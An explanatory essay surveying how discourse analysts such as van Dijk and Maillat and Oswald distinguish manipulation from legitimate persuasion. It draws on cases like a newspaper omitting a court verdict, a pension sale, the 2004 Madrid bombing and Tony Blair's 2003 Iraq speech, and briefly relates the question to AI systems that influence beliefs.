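# Manipulation and legitimate persuasion: how discourse analysts tell them apart, and what follows for AI systems that influence beliefs

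## What do discourse analysts mean by manipulation and persuasion?

Discourse analysts, most of them linguists, study language in use. They examine speeches, news reports, advertisements and conversations together with the situations in which people produce and receive them, and they call language studied this way *discourse*. Since the 1970s, some of them have tried to distinguish manipulation from fair persuasion. They began with politicians, newspapers and salesmen, but the same question now arises for AI systems, which also influence what people believe.

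A woman who wants her elderly father to stop driving might write to him, "The optician says your eyesight is below the legal limit for driving, and you have hit the gatepost twice this month. I think you should give up the car. If you see it differently, tell me why." Or she might write, "I lay awake again last night, picturing the children in the back of your car. Everyone in the family thinks you should give it up. If something happens, you will have to live with it."

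Both messages urge the same belief. Most readers would call the one about the sleepless night manipulative but would have some trouble saying why. It need not contain any falsehoods, since the daughter may well have lain awake and the family may well agree. It works on fear and guilt, but it is sensible to fear for the children when a driver cannot see. The daughter does not hide what she wants. Perhaps the fault is that she gives her father nothing to check and no room to answer, but a health warning on a cigarette packet also leaves no room for an answer, and few people call that manipulation. The message about the optician would look much less innocent if the same true sentences came from a nephew who hopes to get the car.

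### The vocabulary

*Influence*, the broadest term, is any communication that changes what someone believes or does, fair or not. Linguists use *persuasion* in more than one way. Rüdiger and Dayter (2025), in *Persuasion and Influence in Linguistic Research*, start from an older definition by Schmidt and Kess, for whom persuading is "inducing a voluntary change in someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour" by means of a message. "Voluntary" rules out *coercion*, in which a person gives way to force or threats. The linguist Robin Lakoff made the same distinction with the example of aiming a gun at somebody's head, which may be effective but is not persuasion through discourse.

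The word "voluntary" does not rule out trickery. Someone who buys a worthless insurance policy after a dishonest sales pitch still signs voluntarily, in the sense that nobody forced them to. This definition of persuasion therefore covers both fair and unfair methods, and Rüdiger and Dayter see no contradiction in writing about "malicious persuasion". Their volume has a part on the "dark side" of persuasion, with chapters on pick-up artists and on how misogynist forums draw in new members. They also note that later linguists widened the term again, to cover talk that only strengthens what an audience already believes. A forum where people who are giving up smoking encourage one another to keep going would count.

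The other usage treats persuasion as the legitimate opposite of manipulation. In *Discurso y manipulación* (2006), Teun van Dijk, a Dutch linguist whose work recurs throughout this debate, writes that people being persuaded are free to believe or act as they please, depending on whether they accept the arguments, whereas manipulation gives them a more passive role, as victims. Maillat and Oswald (2013) follow a third pattern in *Biases and constraints in communication*. They set argumentation, persuasion and manipulation side by side and suggest that each constrains the audience's handling of information in a different way. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "persuasion" in a title, including the title of a paper on AI, whether the author thinks the influence was fair. *Legitimate persuasion* is a safer name for the narrow sense, which is influence that leaves hearers free to weigh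 the reasons and reject them.

*Manipulation* is influence that somebody judges illegitimate, but people disagree about what makes it illegitimate. The verb originally applied to objects. ICAR's *Manipulation*, an entry in a French research laboratory's online dictionary of argumentation, distinguishes manipulating an object, such as a container or a patient's spine, from manipulating a person, which means using people "as objects or instruments". Billig and Marinho's *Manipulating information and manipulating* (2014) draws a related distinction in political speech between manipulating information and manipulating people. Either can happen without the other. An official can falsify a table of figures that nobody reads, and a speaker can manipulate an audience using only correct figures.

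*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, and analysts disagree about how far it overlaps with manipulation. ICAR takes the strong view that lying is the basis of manipulation. Its example is a salesman who sells a large encyclopedia to people who can hardly read, have no use for it and cannot pay. He passes off the sale as a friendly chat, so that they barely notice they have bought anything. Each of his remarks might be true, but ICAR can still call this lying because it counts the "passive lie", the failure to tell the whole truth or the relevant parts of it. But nobody ever tells the whole truth, so analysts must decide which omissions are relevant, and that raises the same disagreements as deciding what counts as manipulation. The daughter's sleepless night is even harder to explain as lying, since it is not obvious that her father ends up believing anything false.

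Deception is not always clearly manipulation. Parents used to deceive children for the sake of their health by disguising the taste of cod liver oil. Rüdiger and Dayter connect manipulation with a change that is not in the hearer's interest, and by that condition the parents were not manipulating their children. Some of the monks whom John Calvin attacked in 1543 made a similar excuse, admitting that their multiplying relics of the True Cross were "pious frauds" meant to stir devotion. Calvin disagreed with them about what was good for the faithful, and called the relics inventions for deceiving silly folks.

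There is also no sharp line between coercion and manipulation. A person can threaten, bribe, flatter or plead until someone agrees to do something they still dislike, and ICAR leaves open whether someone who gives in this way has been manipulated.

*Propaganda* usually refers to influence on the scale of a public, above all in politics, where it includes news management and spin. This term also overlaps with argumentation. The dictionary entry quotes a 1950 definition of propaganda, "the creation, transformation or confirmation of opinions", next to a famous 1958 account of argumentation, which covers the techniques that induce or increase the mind's adherence to a thesis. The two descriptions nearly coincide, except that propagandists also use images, music and mass demonstrations. *Disinformation*, which is common in modern propaganda, is false information that people spread on purpose,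 whereas misinformation is spread by mistake.

Manipulation and persuasion do not each have their own set of verbal devices. The survey by Rüdiger and Dayter reports that manipulators, seducers and propagandists use much the same devices as the members of the stop-smoking forum. One of its examples is an analysis of the American Declaration of Independence, in which the grammar repeatedly presents the king as a despot who acts and the population as blameless people who suffer. An admirer of the Declaration will call that fair persuasion, while George III would presumably have called it manipulation. An analyst can show how a text is built by counting its metaphors or emotive adjectives, but the count alone cannot establish whether the text is manipulative.

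### Where the question came from

The problem of telling manipulation from persuasion is much older than the word "manipulation". Plato classed rhetoric with flattery in the *Gorgias*. Aristotle took a more favourable view, dividing persuasion into argument (*logos*), the audience's emotions (*pathos*) and the speaker's credibility (*ethos*), and treating all three as parts of a skill that could be taught. The linguist Paul Chilton observes that whether people regarded persuasion as manipulation depended on how they viewed rhetoric. By his account, "manipulate" became current in English only in the mid-nineteenth century, first in the sense of shaping something by hand and soon after in the sense of skilfully treating someone unfairly for one's own advantage.

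The modern research began at the University of East Anglia in the 1970s, where Roger Fowler and his colleagues developed critical linguistics. They held that grammar and vocabulary carry a view of society. For example, a newspaper can truthfully report the same event as police shooting protesters or as protesters dying in clashes. In *It Is Easy to Miss Something You Are Not Looking For*, Oswald (2014) credits *Language and Control*, the 1979 book by Fowler, Bob Hodge, Gunther Kress and Tony Trew, with opening an extremely productive line of work on public language.

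Critical discourse analysis (CDA), which many of its practitioners now call critical discourse studies (CDS), grew out of this work. Norman Fairclough at Lancaster, Ruth Wodak and van Dijk became its best-known figures. In *Critical Discourse Analysis*, van Dijk (2015) describes it as the study of how text and talk enact, reproduce, legitimate and resist inequality and the abuse of social power. Manipulation was one of its topics from the start, though van Dijk complained in 2006 that scholars used the notion impressionistically and had no systematic theory of it.

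Meanwhile, researchers in pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how hearers work out what a speaker means, had approached manipulation by asking what happens in the hearer's mind. *Manipulation and Ideologies in the Twentieth Century* (de Saussure and Schulz, 2005) brought the two groups together in twelve papers on how speakers use language to implant beliefs that suit them. Most of the material comes from totalitarian regimes, including *Mein Kampf*, Ceaușescu's speeches and the Nazi government's instructions to the press. One chapter deals with racist manipulation by right-wing populists in five Western European countries. Because hardly anyone doubts that Nazi propaganda was manipulative, it is much more useful for studying how manipulation works than for finding where manipulation ends and legitimate persuasion begins.

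The editors' project did not produce agreement. Maillat and Oswald (2009) reviewed the existing criteria and judged the question "far from being settled". When Oswald, Maillat and de Saussure (2016) surveyed the field again in *Deceptive and uncooperative verbal communication*, they had to cover ancient rhetoric, argumentation theory, communication science, CDA and several schools of pragmatics.

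### An observer's category

One reason for the disagreement is who uses the word "manipulation". Van Dijk remarks that it is typically an observer's category, which critical analysts apply but few speakers would apply to their own speech. A speaker can promise or warn by saying "I promise" or "I warn you", but saying "I am manipulating you" would undermine the manipulation.

People who are manipulated do use the word "manipulation", but mostly after the fact. Van Dijk's example is the Madrid train bombing of March 2004, which the Spanish government under José María Aznar tried to blame on the Basque group ETA. He writes that once it became clear that Al Qaeda was responsible, voters felt manipulated and voted Aznar's party out of office. Those who had believed the government are unlikely to have called its statements manipulative while they still believed them.

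So "manipulation" is a judgment that one party makes about another, and the judge's own position matters. In his 2015 account, van Dijk says that critical discourse analysts "take an explicit position" and want to expose and ultimately challenge social inequality. The worry is that an analyst who already thinks a government is in the wrong will find manipulation in its speeches, while the government's supporters will find arguments in the same sentences. Ruth Breeze, who collected the criticisms of critical discourse analysis, records a related complaint that its studies are largely negative and that scholars should pay more attention to discourse that does some good.

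Verdicts of manipulation are not necessarily arbitrary. People rarely call themselves perjurers either, yet courts can prove perjury. But the analyst needs evidence that could persuade someone with different politics. Billig and Marinho look for such evidence in speeches from the Portuguese parliament's 2004 celebration of the April revolution. They advise scholars to stop treating manipulation as an entity and to examine particular acts of manipulating. They also argue that an investigator can give evidence that a speaker knowingly misled people, without claiming to have shown that the speaker controlled their minds. There is a limit to what linguists can do alone because, as ICAR points out, no formal procedure reveals a lie, and exposing one takes substantial knowledge of the subject the speaker was talking about.

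### Grice's maxims

Much of the debate about misleading speech uses terms from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described conversation as a cooperative activity. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the principle into four groups of maxims: *quantity* (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), *quality* (do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), *relation* (be relevant) and *manner* (be clear, brief and orderly). Grice was more concerned with how hearers interpret speech than with whether speakers obey the maxims. Hearers assume that the speaker is cooperating and fill in whatever would make sense of what was said. If an estate agent says that a surveyor inspected the roof last month, the buyer concludes that the roof passed, because otherwise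 the agent would have mentioned it. If the roof failed, the agent has said nothing false, but the buyer has reached a false belief by assuming cooperation. Van Dijk warns against treating the maxims as a test of manipulation, because people sometimes lie for good reasons or tell half a story legitimately, and irrelevant chat is among the most common forms of everyday talk.

### The candidate criteria

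Most definitions of manipulation combine several marks. *Manipulation as an ideological tool in the political genre of Parliamentary discourses*, a study of a speech in which the Spanish prime minister Mariano Rajoy defended his party against charges of corruption, takes four from the 2005 volume alone: intention, covertness, benefit to the speaker and an unequal relation between the parties. Across the wider literature the main proposals are these:

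- A powerful group or institution abuses its position, and in particular its access to public discourse, to control what less powerful people believe.
- The change of mind serves the speaker's interests and damages the hearer's.
- The hearer lacks knowledge that would help them resist, and the speaker is aware of the gap.
- The speaker conceals something from the hearer, such as an aim, an identity or a technique.
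- The speaker intends the improper influence and does not merely happen to exert it.
- The message exploits regular weaknesses in human thinking, which Maillat and Oswald discuss under the psychologists' name of "cognitive illusions".
- The speaker breaks the rules of reasonable argument while appearing to keep them.

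## Is manipulation an abuse of power?

Van Dijk argued in 2006 that it is. He treats manipulation as a kind of domination, by which he means the abuse of power. Maillat and Oswald (2009), in *Defining Manipulative Discourse*, who reject his definition, quote its central claim, that manipulators lead other people into beliefs and actions that benefit the manipulator and go "against the best interests of the manipulated". Van Dijk adds further conditions elsewhere in the paper. Put together, they make a definition with four parts:

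1. The speaker acts as a member of a dominant group or institution, with privileged access to public discourse.
2. The resulting belief or action serves the speaker and harms the hearer.
3. The hearer lacks the knowledge to see what the speaker really wants or what the belief or action will lead to.
4. The influence violates the hearer's rights.

He is less strict about the hearer's lack of knowledge than about the rest. In his account, victims of manipulation normally lack the relevant knowledge, but he does not claim that they always do.

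### The speaker's position

In van Dijk's view, dominant groups have special control over scarce resources, including money, property and access to public discourse. He calls the people who have most of this access *symbolic elites*, such as politicians, journalists, scholars, writers and teachers. They reach large audiences through parliamentary debates, news reports, textbooks and television. Their position gives them this access, and using it helps them keep their position. Van Dijk wrote before the public began asking AI systems questions, and there is now a good case for adding the companies that develop those systems to his list.

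Much of this power takes effect before anyone speaks. In *Discourse, Power and Symbolic Elites*, a 2010 magazine essay, van Dijk points out that professors set the exams, judges decide who may speak in court, and editors decide whom the newspaper will interview. Fairclough's earlier *Language and Power* (1989) similarly distinguishes power *in* discourse from power *behind* it. In one of his examples, a doctor teaching medical students exercises power in discourse when he interrupts a student and tells him when to begin examining a baby. Power behind discourse lies in the conventions that entitle the doctor to interrupt, and in the arrangements that determine who learns to speak as a doctor at all. A more courteous doctor would interrupt less, but the student would still have to follow the conventions.

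Power behind discourse helps explain how newspaper readers can get a lopsided picture even when nobody lies to them. If reporters habitually telephone ministers and rarely telephone immigrants, the ministers' view of immigration will dominate the coverage. But this is a problem for a definition of manipulation that requires a manipulator. The reporters may be following the long-standing practice of their trade, and van Dijk expects them to answer his criticism by saying that they only report the facts, or by blaming politicians who exploit the news. Evidence that the conventions favour ministers is not enough to show that any particular reporter manipulated anyone.

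Powerful speakers do not always manipulate, either. Van Dijk accepts that dominant groups also inform, teach and persuade. Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, give the example of a government minister who offers a trade union's executive reasons for calling off a strike. The executive already knows all the arguments, and the strike goes ahead. If the arguments had been new to the executive, and good, the minister could have persuaded it fairly, even though he held high office and stood to gain. Burnell and Reeve hold that people who are persuaded come to have reasons, whereas people can be influenced without doing any reasoning. They write that an advertisement can influence someone without their knowing it, but cannot persuade them without their knowing it. The minister's rank puts him in a good position to manipulate the union, but one has to look at what he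 told it to find out whether he did.

### The newspaper and the candidate

Van Dijk's main illustration is a newspaper that gives incomplete or biased information about a politician during an election campaign to influence the vote. Suppose the paper puts a fraud charge against a candidate on its front page in March. In April a court clears her, but the paper, which supports her opponent and gains if that opponent wins, does not report it. The editor belongs to the symbolic elites and reaches many thousands of readers, few of whom can answer in print. Readers who see no other news cannot tell from the April editions that anything is missing.

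Van Dijk considers this manipulation because he also assumes that readers have a right to be duly informed about the candidates in an election. He uses "duly" to mean that the information is balanced, relatively complete, unbiased and relevant. A newspaper may still support its own candidate if it uses arguments and facts and does not lie, distort or leave out very important information. An editorial in April arguing that the cleared candidate would make a bad mayor would be legitimate persuasion, but failing to report the verdict would be manipulation.

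It is harder to say whether the paper harmed its readers. A reader who would have been better off under the cleared candidate was harmed by being misled. But another may have benefited from the deception, because the paper's favourite won and then cut his taxes and mended his street. If manipulation must harm the hearer, the paper manipulated only the first reader, although both read the same pages and neither knew about the verdict. The paper wronged both readers, however, if what matters is their right to proper information.

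Van Dijk does not discuss the lucky reader, but he concludes that the standard of legitimacy must rest on the hearer's rights. He begins by calling any practice illegitimate if it favours only one party's interests and harms the recipients'. He then observes that almost all talk tends to favour the speaker, and that accusations, requests and orders need not serve the hearer at all. He still keeps the interest condition in his definition, and it causes most of the problems that his critics find with the definition.

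The right to due information is hard to apply, because every news report leaves out most of what could be reported. Van Dijk refers to journalists' professional codes but admits that such principles are rather vague. The editor and the candidate will probably disagree about how important the verdict was. Still, the candidate can hold the paper to a rule that its own profession has accepted, so the two can argue about something other than their politics.

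### Two simpler tests

Van Dijk considers a norm that hearers should always be properly informed of the speaker's purposes and intentions, but rejects it as too strict. In many kinds of talk, people leave their purposes unstated and hearers work them out from the situation. A shopkeeper who tells a customer that a coat suits her need not add that he hopes to sell it. Under a rule of full disclosure, he would be at fault along with the dishonest newspaper. The rule might also be too lenient on the newspaper. If the editor printed "We want her opponent to win" at the top of every page, readers would know his purpose but still not know about the verdict.

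Van Dijk also rejects Grice's maxims as a test, since decent people break them every day. A breach can be one feature of a manipulative text, but it is not what makes the text wrong. Three years earlier, however, in *The Discourse-Knowledge Interface*, van Dijk (2003) had applied what he calls a variant of Grice's principles to newspapers. He expects them not to lie deliberately, to give the essential information about events, and to leave out irrelevant personal details that might hurt people, such as the ethnic group of someone who has committed a crime. Grice thinks speakers should be truthful and relevant because they share a purpose in the conversation, while van Dijk derives the newspaper's duties from what a powerful institution owes the public. A private speaker who leaves out part of a story may therefore break a maxim without failing in any duty of that sort.

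The account still needs a reason why these violations matter, but van Dijk does not argue for one. He refers to the principles of a just and democratic society and to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, says that a full explanation is beyond the scope of his paper, and accepts without further analysis that manipulation is illegitimate because it reproduces, or can reproduce, inequality. Many readers will agree, but someone who thinks that certain inequalities are deserved, or that a government may mislead the public to keep it safe, would want an argument.

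Violating rights and reproducing inequality also may not always go together. A fund manager who cheats a millionaire with a false prospectus violates the millionaire's rights but does very little to reproduce inequality. Van Dijk could say that this is fraud and of no great interest to critical discourse studies. He would then be identifying manipulation by its effect on inequality, and rights would explain only part of what is wrong with it.

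### What the hearer does not know

Lack of knowledge makes people vulnerable partly because speakers leave much unsaid. Van Dijk compares discourse to an iceberg, because speakers state the new information and leave hearers to fill in most of the rest from what they already know. Hearers without that background knowledge cannot fill the gaps and may not notice them.

Suppose a financial adviser truthfully tells a nurse that a certain fund has grown faster than her present pension scheme. Someone who understood pensions would ask about the charges and about the guaranteed income she would give up by moving, but the nurse does not know to ask. She would also be more careful if she knew that the adviser earns a commission on the transfer. He has read on her application form that she is afraid of being poor in old age, so he knows which subject to raise. He knows more than she does about pensions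 and his own motives, and he knows what she fears. Each of these advantages makes the others more useful to him. If she knew about the commission, for instance, she might take the form to somebody who could explain the charges.

Van Dijk's examples are political. In one, governments and news media talk about immigration in a way that leads ordinary citizens to blame immigrants, rather than government policy, for unemployment. To resist this, citizens would need to know something about the causes of unemployment, which most people have had little occasion to learn. In the 2010 essay, van Dijk writes that many of us know too little about international affairs and the economy to fully understand what politicians, professors and journalists tell us. He thinks readers have their own opinions and ideologies and often reject what they read. But ignorance makes it harder for them to do so on good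 grounds.

But a listener's lack of knowledge cannot be enough to make persuasion manipulative, or every lesson would be manipulative. Most patients cannot check a doctor's reading of a scan, and a child who learns that the earth goes round the sun usually has to take the teacher's word for it. In 2003 van Dijk proposed a rule that scholars, politicians, journalists and legal specialists should use their specialised knowledge only for citizens' benefit, and not to harm, exclude or marginalise them. Suppose that one surgeon recommends an operation because the patient needs it, and another recommends the same operation because the clinic earns a fee. They may use identical words, and their patients may be equally ignorant, but by van Dijk's rule only the second surgeon is abusing his knowledge. The patient cannot see the difference, though a second opinion from a doctor with nothing to gain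 might reveal it.

Van Dijk finds the teacher a harder case. He asks when a professor's influence on her students stops being beneficial and becomes manipulation, and he answers only that the difference between legitimate and illegitimate control is "probably quite fuzzy". He admits that people like himself shape the ideologies of others. They raise their children to hold democratic beliefs, and they may want to spread feminist views or make people more aware of the environment. He does not seem to think any of this is wrong. His example of how elites gain control over many opinions at once is a neo-liberal ideology about markets and jobs. An economist who teaches that free markets help the poor would presumably reply that she too has her students' interests at heart. The rule that experts should benefit their hearers does not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what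 benefits the students.

A knowledge gap may not be necessary for manipulation either. When the daughter wrote to her elderly father about her sleepless night, he already knew that his eyesight was failing and that children rode in his car, and he could see what she wanted. If her message was manipulative, it worked through guilt and fear, and hardly through anything she knew that he didn't.

### Who keeps the hearer ignorant?

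In a later work, *Discurso, conocimiento, poder y política*, van Dijk (2010) asks where the gap comes from. He remarks that people teach, learn, sell and consume knowledge, which does not simply grow in them, and that powerful institutions have a large part in deciding who gets which kind. He wants discourse analysts to study what the news media emphasise or hide, which accounts of society get into school textbooks, and which research is funded, left unfunded or even banned. He calls this critical epistemic discourse analysis, where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge.

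These questions add to the 2006 definition, in which the hearer's ignorance is mostly something the speaker finds and exploits. A doctor did not cause her patient's ignorance of anatomy, but a tobacco company that suppresses its own research and then assures smokers that the science is unsettled has helped create the ignorance it relies on. That seems a worse abuse than exploiting ignorance that already existed, and it is also easier to prove, since the suppressed research may turn up in the company's files.

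In *Knowledge, discourse and domination*, van Dijk argues that powerful people or institutions abuse their power when they manage what their hearers know to serve their own interests. His chief example in both papers is the March 2003 speech in which the British prime minister, Tony Blair, asked the House of Commons to support the invasion of Iraq. Van Dijk considers governments' management of knowledge a crucial factor in the decision by Britain, the United States and their allies to go to war. In such texts he looks for methods such as treating a disputed claim as common knowledge, describing unwelcome matters vaguely, and presenting what is possible as certain.

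The members of parliament Blair addressed had seats in the chamber and access to the press, which puts them among the symbolic elites. But most of them could not see the intelligence reports available to the prime minister. If he manipulated them, his advantage came much more from what he knew than from their general lack of power. Voters listening at home, however, lacked both the reports and seats in parliament. An analyst who looked only for dominant groups addressing dominated ones could therefore miss a large difference in knowledge between members of the same elite.

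Van Dijk's theory of knowledge complicates the question. He defines knowledge as the beliefs that a community accepts by its own standards of evidence, not as justified true belief, the traditional definition in philosophy, and he reserves truth for what people assert. He notes that these standards change, and that much of what passed for knowledge in the Middle Ages is now called superstition. If a whole country believed that immigrants cause unemployment, and its newspapers, schools and ministers all vouched for it, this belief could count as part of the country's knowledge by his definition. An analyst who says that the citizens lack knowledge must then be appealing to another community's standards. Van Dijk does this himself in the 2010 essay, where he states that most economic analyses have shown immigrants' contributions to the economy to be fundamental. He may well be right about the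 economists, but scholars are symbolic elites too, so citizens who want to free themselves from one part of the elite have to trust another.

### Whose interests count?

People can't reliably report whether influence has harmed them, because successful manipulation may leave its victims content. The political theorist Steven Lukes faced this problem in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Other theorists had studied who wins open disputes and who keeps awkward issues off the agenda. Lukes argued that the powerful can also shape what people want, so that no dispute arises. To recognise when this happens, he needed a notion of *real interests*, roughly what people would choose if they were free of that power and could judge for themselves.

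One of Lukes's examples comes from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in American cities. The steel town of Gary, Indiana, where one company dominated the economy, introduced air pollution controls much later than neighbouring East Chicago, and the company had hardly needed to campaign against them. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, as long as clean air did not mean unemployment. The case is easy under that condition, but if controls might close the steelworks, some residents could sensibly prefer the smoke, and an outside observer could not easily say what their real interests were.

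Burnell and Reeve record that Lukes answered both yes and no when he asked whether persuasion is a form of power. Persuasion resembles power because one person causes another to think differently, but it differs because the other person accepts the reasons independently. In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes also gave up the assumption that power over people always works against their interests.

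Maillat and Oswald make a similar point about manipulation with the case of two friends. One is severely, perhaps terminally, ill and has a phobia of needles. The other hears on the news that the local hospital has a new injected treatment that cures some patients and considerably relieves pain in all of them. He gets his friend to go to the hospital without telling him what the treatment involves. Maillat and Oswald call this manipulation, even though both men want the sick man to get better.

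Someone defending the interest condition could say that the trick still harmed the sick man's interest in avoiding needles. Maillat and Oswald reply that this interest is less important than his health, and that frightening him was never the aim. They add that the condition becomes useless if harm to any interest is enough, because people have so many interests that most of what they are told will conflict with at least one.

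Lukes's test does not clearly help either. If the sick man had known about the needle and chosen freely, he might have refused because of his phobia, though without it he would surely have accepted. To say which choice reveals his real interest, one has to decide whether the phobia is part of who he is or an obstacle to his judgment, and his friend has already decided that for him.

The sick man's right to decide about his own treatment explains the wrong done to him better than his interests do. He may be glad afterwards that he went and still object that his friend had no right to deceive him. Van Dijk's account includes the idea of rights, but he cannot easily apply it here because he ties manipulation to domination by groups and institutions, and neither friend represents one.

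Maillat and Oswald also ask on what grounds an analyst's judgment of other people's interests can count as accurate, and they warn that an analyst who relies on interests may find manipulation in every utterance. Van Dijk's treatment of news about immigration gives them some support. In his 2006 paper, the victims are ordinary citizens who blame immigrants for unemployment. In his 2010 essay, he writes that the hostile attitudes produced by such coverage are "in our best interests", because they help white Europeans keep control of their societies, and that they harm the newcomers. Since most of the readers are white Europeans, the coverage harms its readers by the 2006 account but benefits them by the 2010 one. If it benefits them, it does not meet the condition that manipulation harms the hearer, however unjust it may be to immigrants.

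Both descriptions could be true of the same reader, who keeps his standing over the newcomers but no longer understands why he has no job. An analyst would have to weigh the reader's standing against his understanding to decide whether the newspaper had harmed him, and analysts with different politics would weigh them differently.

Van Dijk bases critical research on an explicit ethics that rests on universal human rights, and he does not claim to be neutral. In *Discourse and inequality*, Van Dijk (1994) also reminded his fellow academics that they belong to the symbolic elites. This candour helps readers take his position into account, but they still have to decide whether he is right about what is good for the people he describes.

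### Can the weaker party manipulate?

Maillat and Oswald conclude that manipulation does not require unequal power. They see no reason why children could not manipulate their parents, pupils their teachers, or friends one another. For example, they are willing to call it manipulative when a child who has broken a valuable vase tells his parents that the dog did it, since he has both lied and given a plausible story to support the lie.

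Van Dijk anticipated this objection. He agrees that children can manipulate their parents and students their professors, but he attributes this to opposition, disagreement or personal characteristics rather than to a position of power. His subject is social domination, not what he calls a "manipulating personality". He writes that it only makes sense to speak of manipulation "as defined" when people manipulate others "in their role as a member of a dominant collectivity".

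Van Dijk's words "as defined" make this a question about what he has chosen to study, so the example of the child with the vase does not refute him. He has good reasons for the choice, because a newspaper campaign against a minority can affect how thousands of people vote, whom they employ and how they treat their neighbours, while the child's story about the vase has much smaller effects. A researcher studying how inequality lasts from one generation to the next will learn much more from the newspaper.

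As a result, his definition no longer distinguishes manipulation from legitimate persuasion in general. The child's story resembles the Spanish government's attempt in 2004 to blame ETA for the Madrid bombing. In each case, someone facing blame offered a false explanation that the audience was likely to accept. Van Dijk can explain why the government's version did more damage and why people were more inclined to believe it because it came from a government. But he doesn't explain what the two deceptions have in common, which is what most people want to know when they ask what manipulation is.

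The reply also depends heavily on what "dominant" means. Maillat and Oswald mention a cult leader who gets his followers to willingly give him large sums. He may have no access to parliament or the newspapers, and the public may think him ridiculous. If a dominant group has to be powerful in society at large, he doesn't count as a manipulator. Van Dijk might answer that the man dominates his own organisation, which seems reasonable. But if power over a small circle is enough, it is hard to exclude a swindler who has made a lonely widower depend on him, or even a child who has learned which parent gives in first. Almost everyone who manipulates successfully has some advantage over the victim, so a condition this loose would exclude very little.

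The same difficulty arises when a political movement gains power. Imagine a small party with no seats in parliament and no press coverage. For ten years it distributes leaflets with invented figures about crimes by immigrants, and then it wins an election. On a strict reading of van Dijk's definition, the leaflets were not manipulation until the party came to power, even though the figures and the readers' reasons for believing them had not changed.

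A definition of manipulation can keep the idea of a violated right without requiring a powerful speaker. The chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person being manipulated and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. That would cover the widower and the readers of the leaflets, if what happened to them was unjust, however much social power the swindler or the party had. Like van Dijk, though, anyone who uses this definition first needs an account of which treatment is unjust. Maillat and Oswald instead look for the mark of manipulation in how hearers interpret what they are told. They do not deny that social power helps manipulators succeed, but they point out that a powerful speaker may decide not to manipulate.

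## How does a manipulative text work on its readers?

Showing that a newspaper had the power to mislead its readers, and no right to do so, does not explain how it changed their minds. Oswald (2014) describes how critical discourse analysts took up this question over two or three decades, mainly by studying metaphor and the ways people form beliefs from what others tell them. Van Dijk argues that manipulators influence what people notice, then how they remember events, and finally their general attitudes. Maillat and Oswald's rival account focuses on the moment when a hearer works out what an utterance means.

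### Attention, events and attitudes

Van Dijk begins with short-term memory, where people have to understand speech and print quickly, so they guess and take shortcuts. A headline comes first and in large type, so readers give it more attention and remember it better than the rest. It also announces the topic, which readers use to organise the details. Suppose that the newspaper in the election campaign did report that the court had cleared the candidate, but only in the last line of a story headed "Candidate owes £90 in parking fines". Most readers would remember a story about fines, even if every word were true.

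Obscure wording hinders understanding. Van Dijk also mentions fast or indistinct speech, complicated sentences and unfamiliar topics. A pension company that wants a nurse to transfer her savings could print "Your money could grow faster" at the top of a leaflet and explain the charges at the bottom in a sixty-word sentence about levies and schedules. Van Dijk notes that legal and medical texts are often hard to follow because their writers were not writing mainly for clients. He considers such texts manipulative when the writers obstruct understanding on purpose.

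Readers of a news report form what van Dijk calls a *mental model*, a personal memory representation of the event that includes their opinions and feelings about it. Readers' models differ because they draw on different experiences. People rely on these models when they later recall the event or learn from it, so a manipulator tries to get the audience to form a model that suits him. He might describe his own good deeds at length and his bad ones briefly, or shift the blame for a harm onto its victims.

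After the Madrid bombings of 2004, Aznar and his interior minister, Acebes, tried to influence one part of the public's model of the attack, namely who was responsible. Everyone knew that bombs had exploded on trains. The government blamed ETA, and van Dijk points out that this fitted Aznar's existing policy against the group. The attack seemed to confirm that policy if ETA was responsible, but if it was Al Qaeda, voters could connect the attack with Aznar's support for the war in Iraq.

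A government gains more from influencing shared attitudes than how people understand a single event, because shared attitudes are more stable and affect how whole groups judge many situations. For example, once citizens associate immigration with crime, ministers do not have to argue the case again each time migrants arrive by boat.

Van Dijk's main example of how an event becomes an attitude is the American government's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most people already had a vivid and painful mental model of that day. By his account, the government, with help from the news media, encouraged them to see it as a struggle between an innocent "us" and an evil "them". Repeated messages and references to later attacks then turned this model into a general attitude to terrorism. He argues that, as a result, citizens accepted higher military spending, wars abroad and restrictions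 on civil liberties, believing that these measures protected them. In his view, the measures served the interests of the government and of companies that made weapons and security equipment.

Van Dijk does not measure anyone's attitudes before and after, so this account of what happened is plausible but not demonstrated. It can also be sensible to generalise from one event, as when people conclude from one terrorist attack that there may be others. An analyst who calls their fear manipulated needs to show that somebody made it greater than the danger justified.

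### Tony Blair's speech of 18 March 2003

Van Dijk applies his theory to Blair's speech on Iraq to the House of Commons. He looks for a pattern he calls the *ideological square*, in which speakers emphasise what is good about "us" and bad about "them", and play down what is bad about "us" and good about "them". They can do this through their choice of topics and words, their use of metaphor, exaggeration and euphemism, and how detailed and explicit they are. Tone of voice, pictures and layout can help, and so can grammar, as when a report describes protesters dying in clashes and leaves out the police.

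He also expects manipulators to stress their own authority or moral superiority, discredit people who disagree, offer what looks like proof of the beliefs they want accepted, and appeal to the audience's emotions and ideology. Most of the examples below come from his two analyses of the speech. Its opening words are from the text that the website LabourList republished in 2016 as *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one*.

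| Device | Example in the speech |
|---|---|
| Presenting oneself favourably | "I do not disrespect the views of those in opposition to mine." |
| Contrasting "us" with "them" | Parliamentary debate is a right that "others struggle for in vain". |
| Appealing to national loyalty | The alternative to war is "to stand British troops down and turn back". |
| Discrediting opponents | Blair says that the Liberal Democrats, who opposed the war, are united in opportunism and error. |
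| Exaggerating | Blair refers to "the central security threat of the 21st century", then in its third year. |
| Giving details | Blair lists quantities of anthrax, mustard gas and other weapons. |
| Being vague | Blair says that action will be necessary if Iraq does not prove that it has disarmed, without mentioning war. |

Blair also opened by saying it was right for the House to debate the issue and pass judgment. Van Dijk considers this misleading because, in his view, Blair had evidently decided on war the year before.

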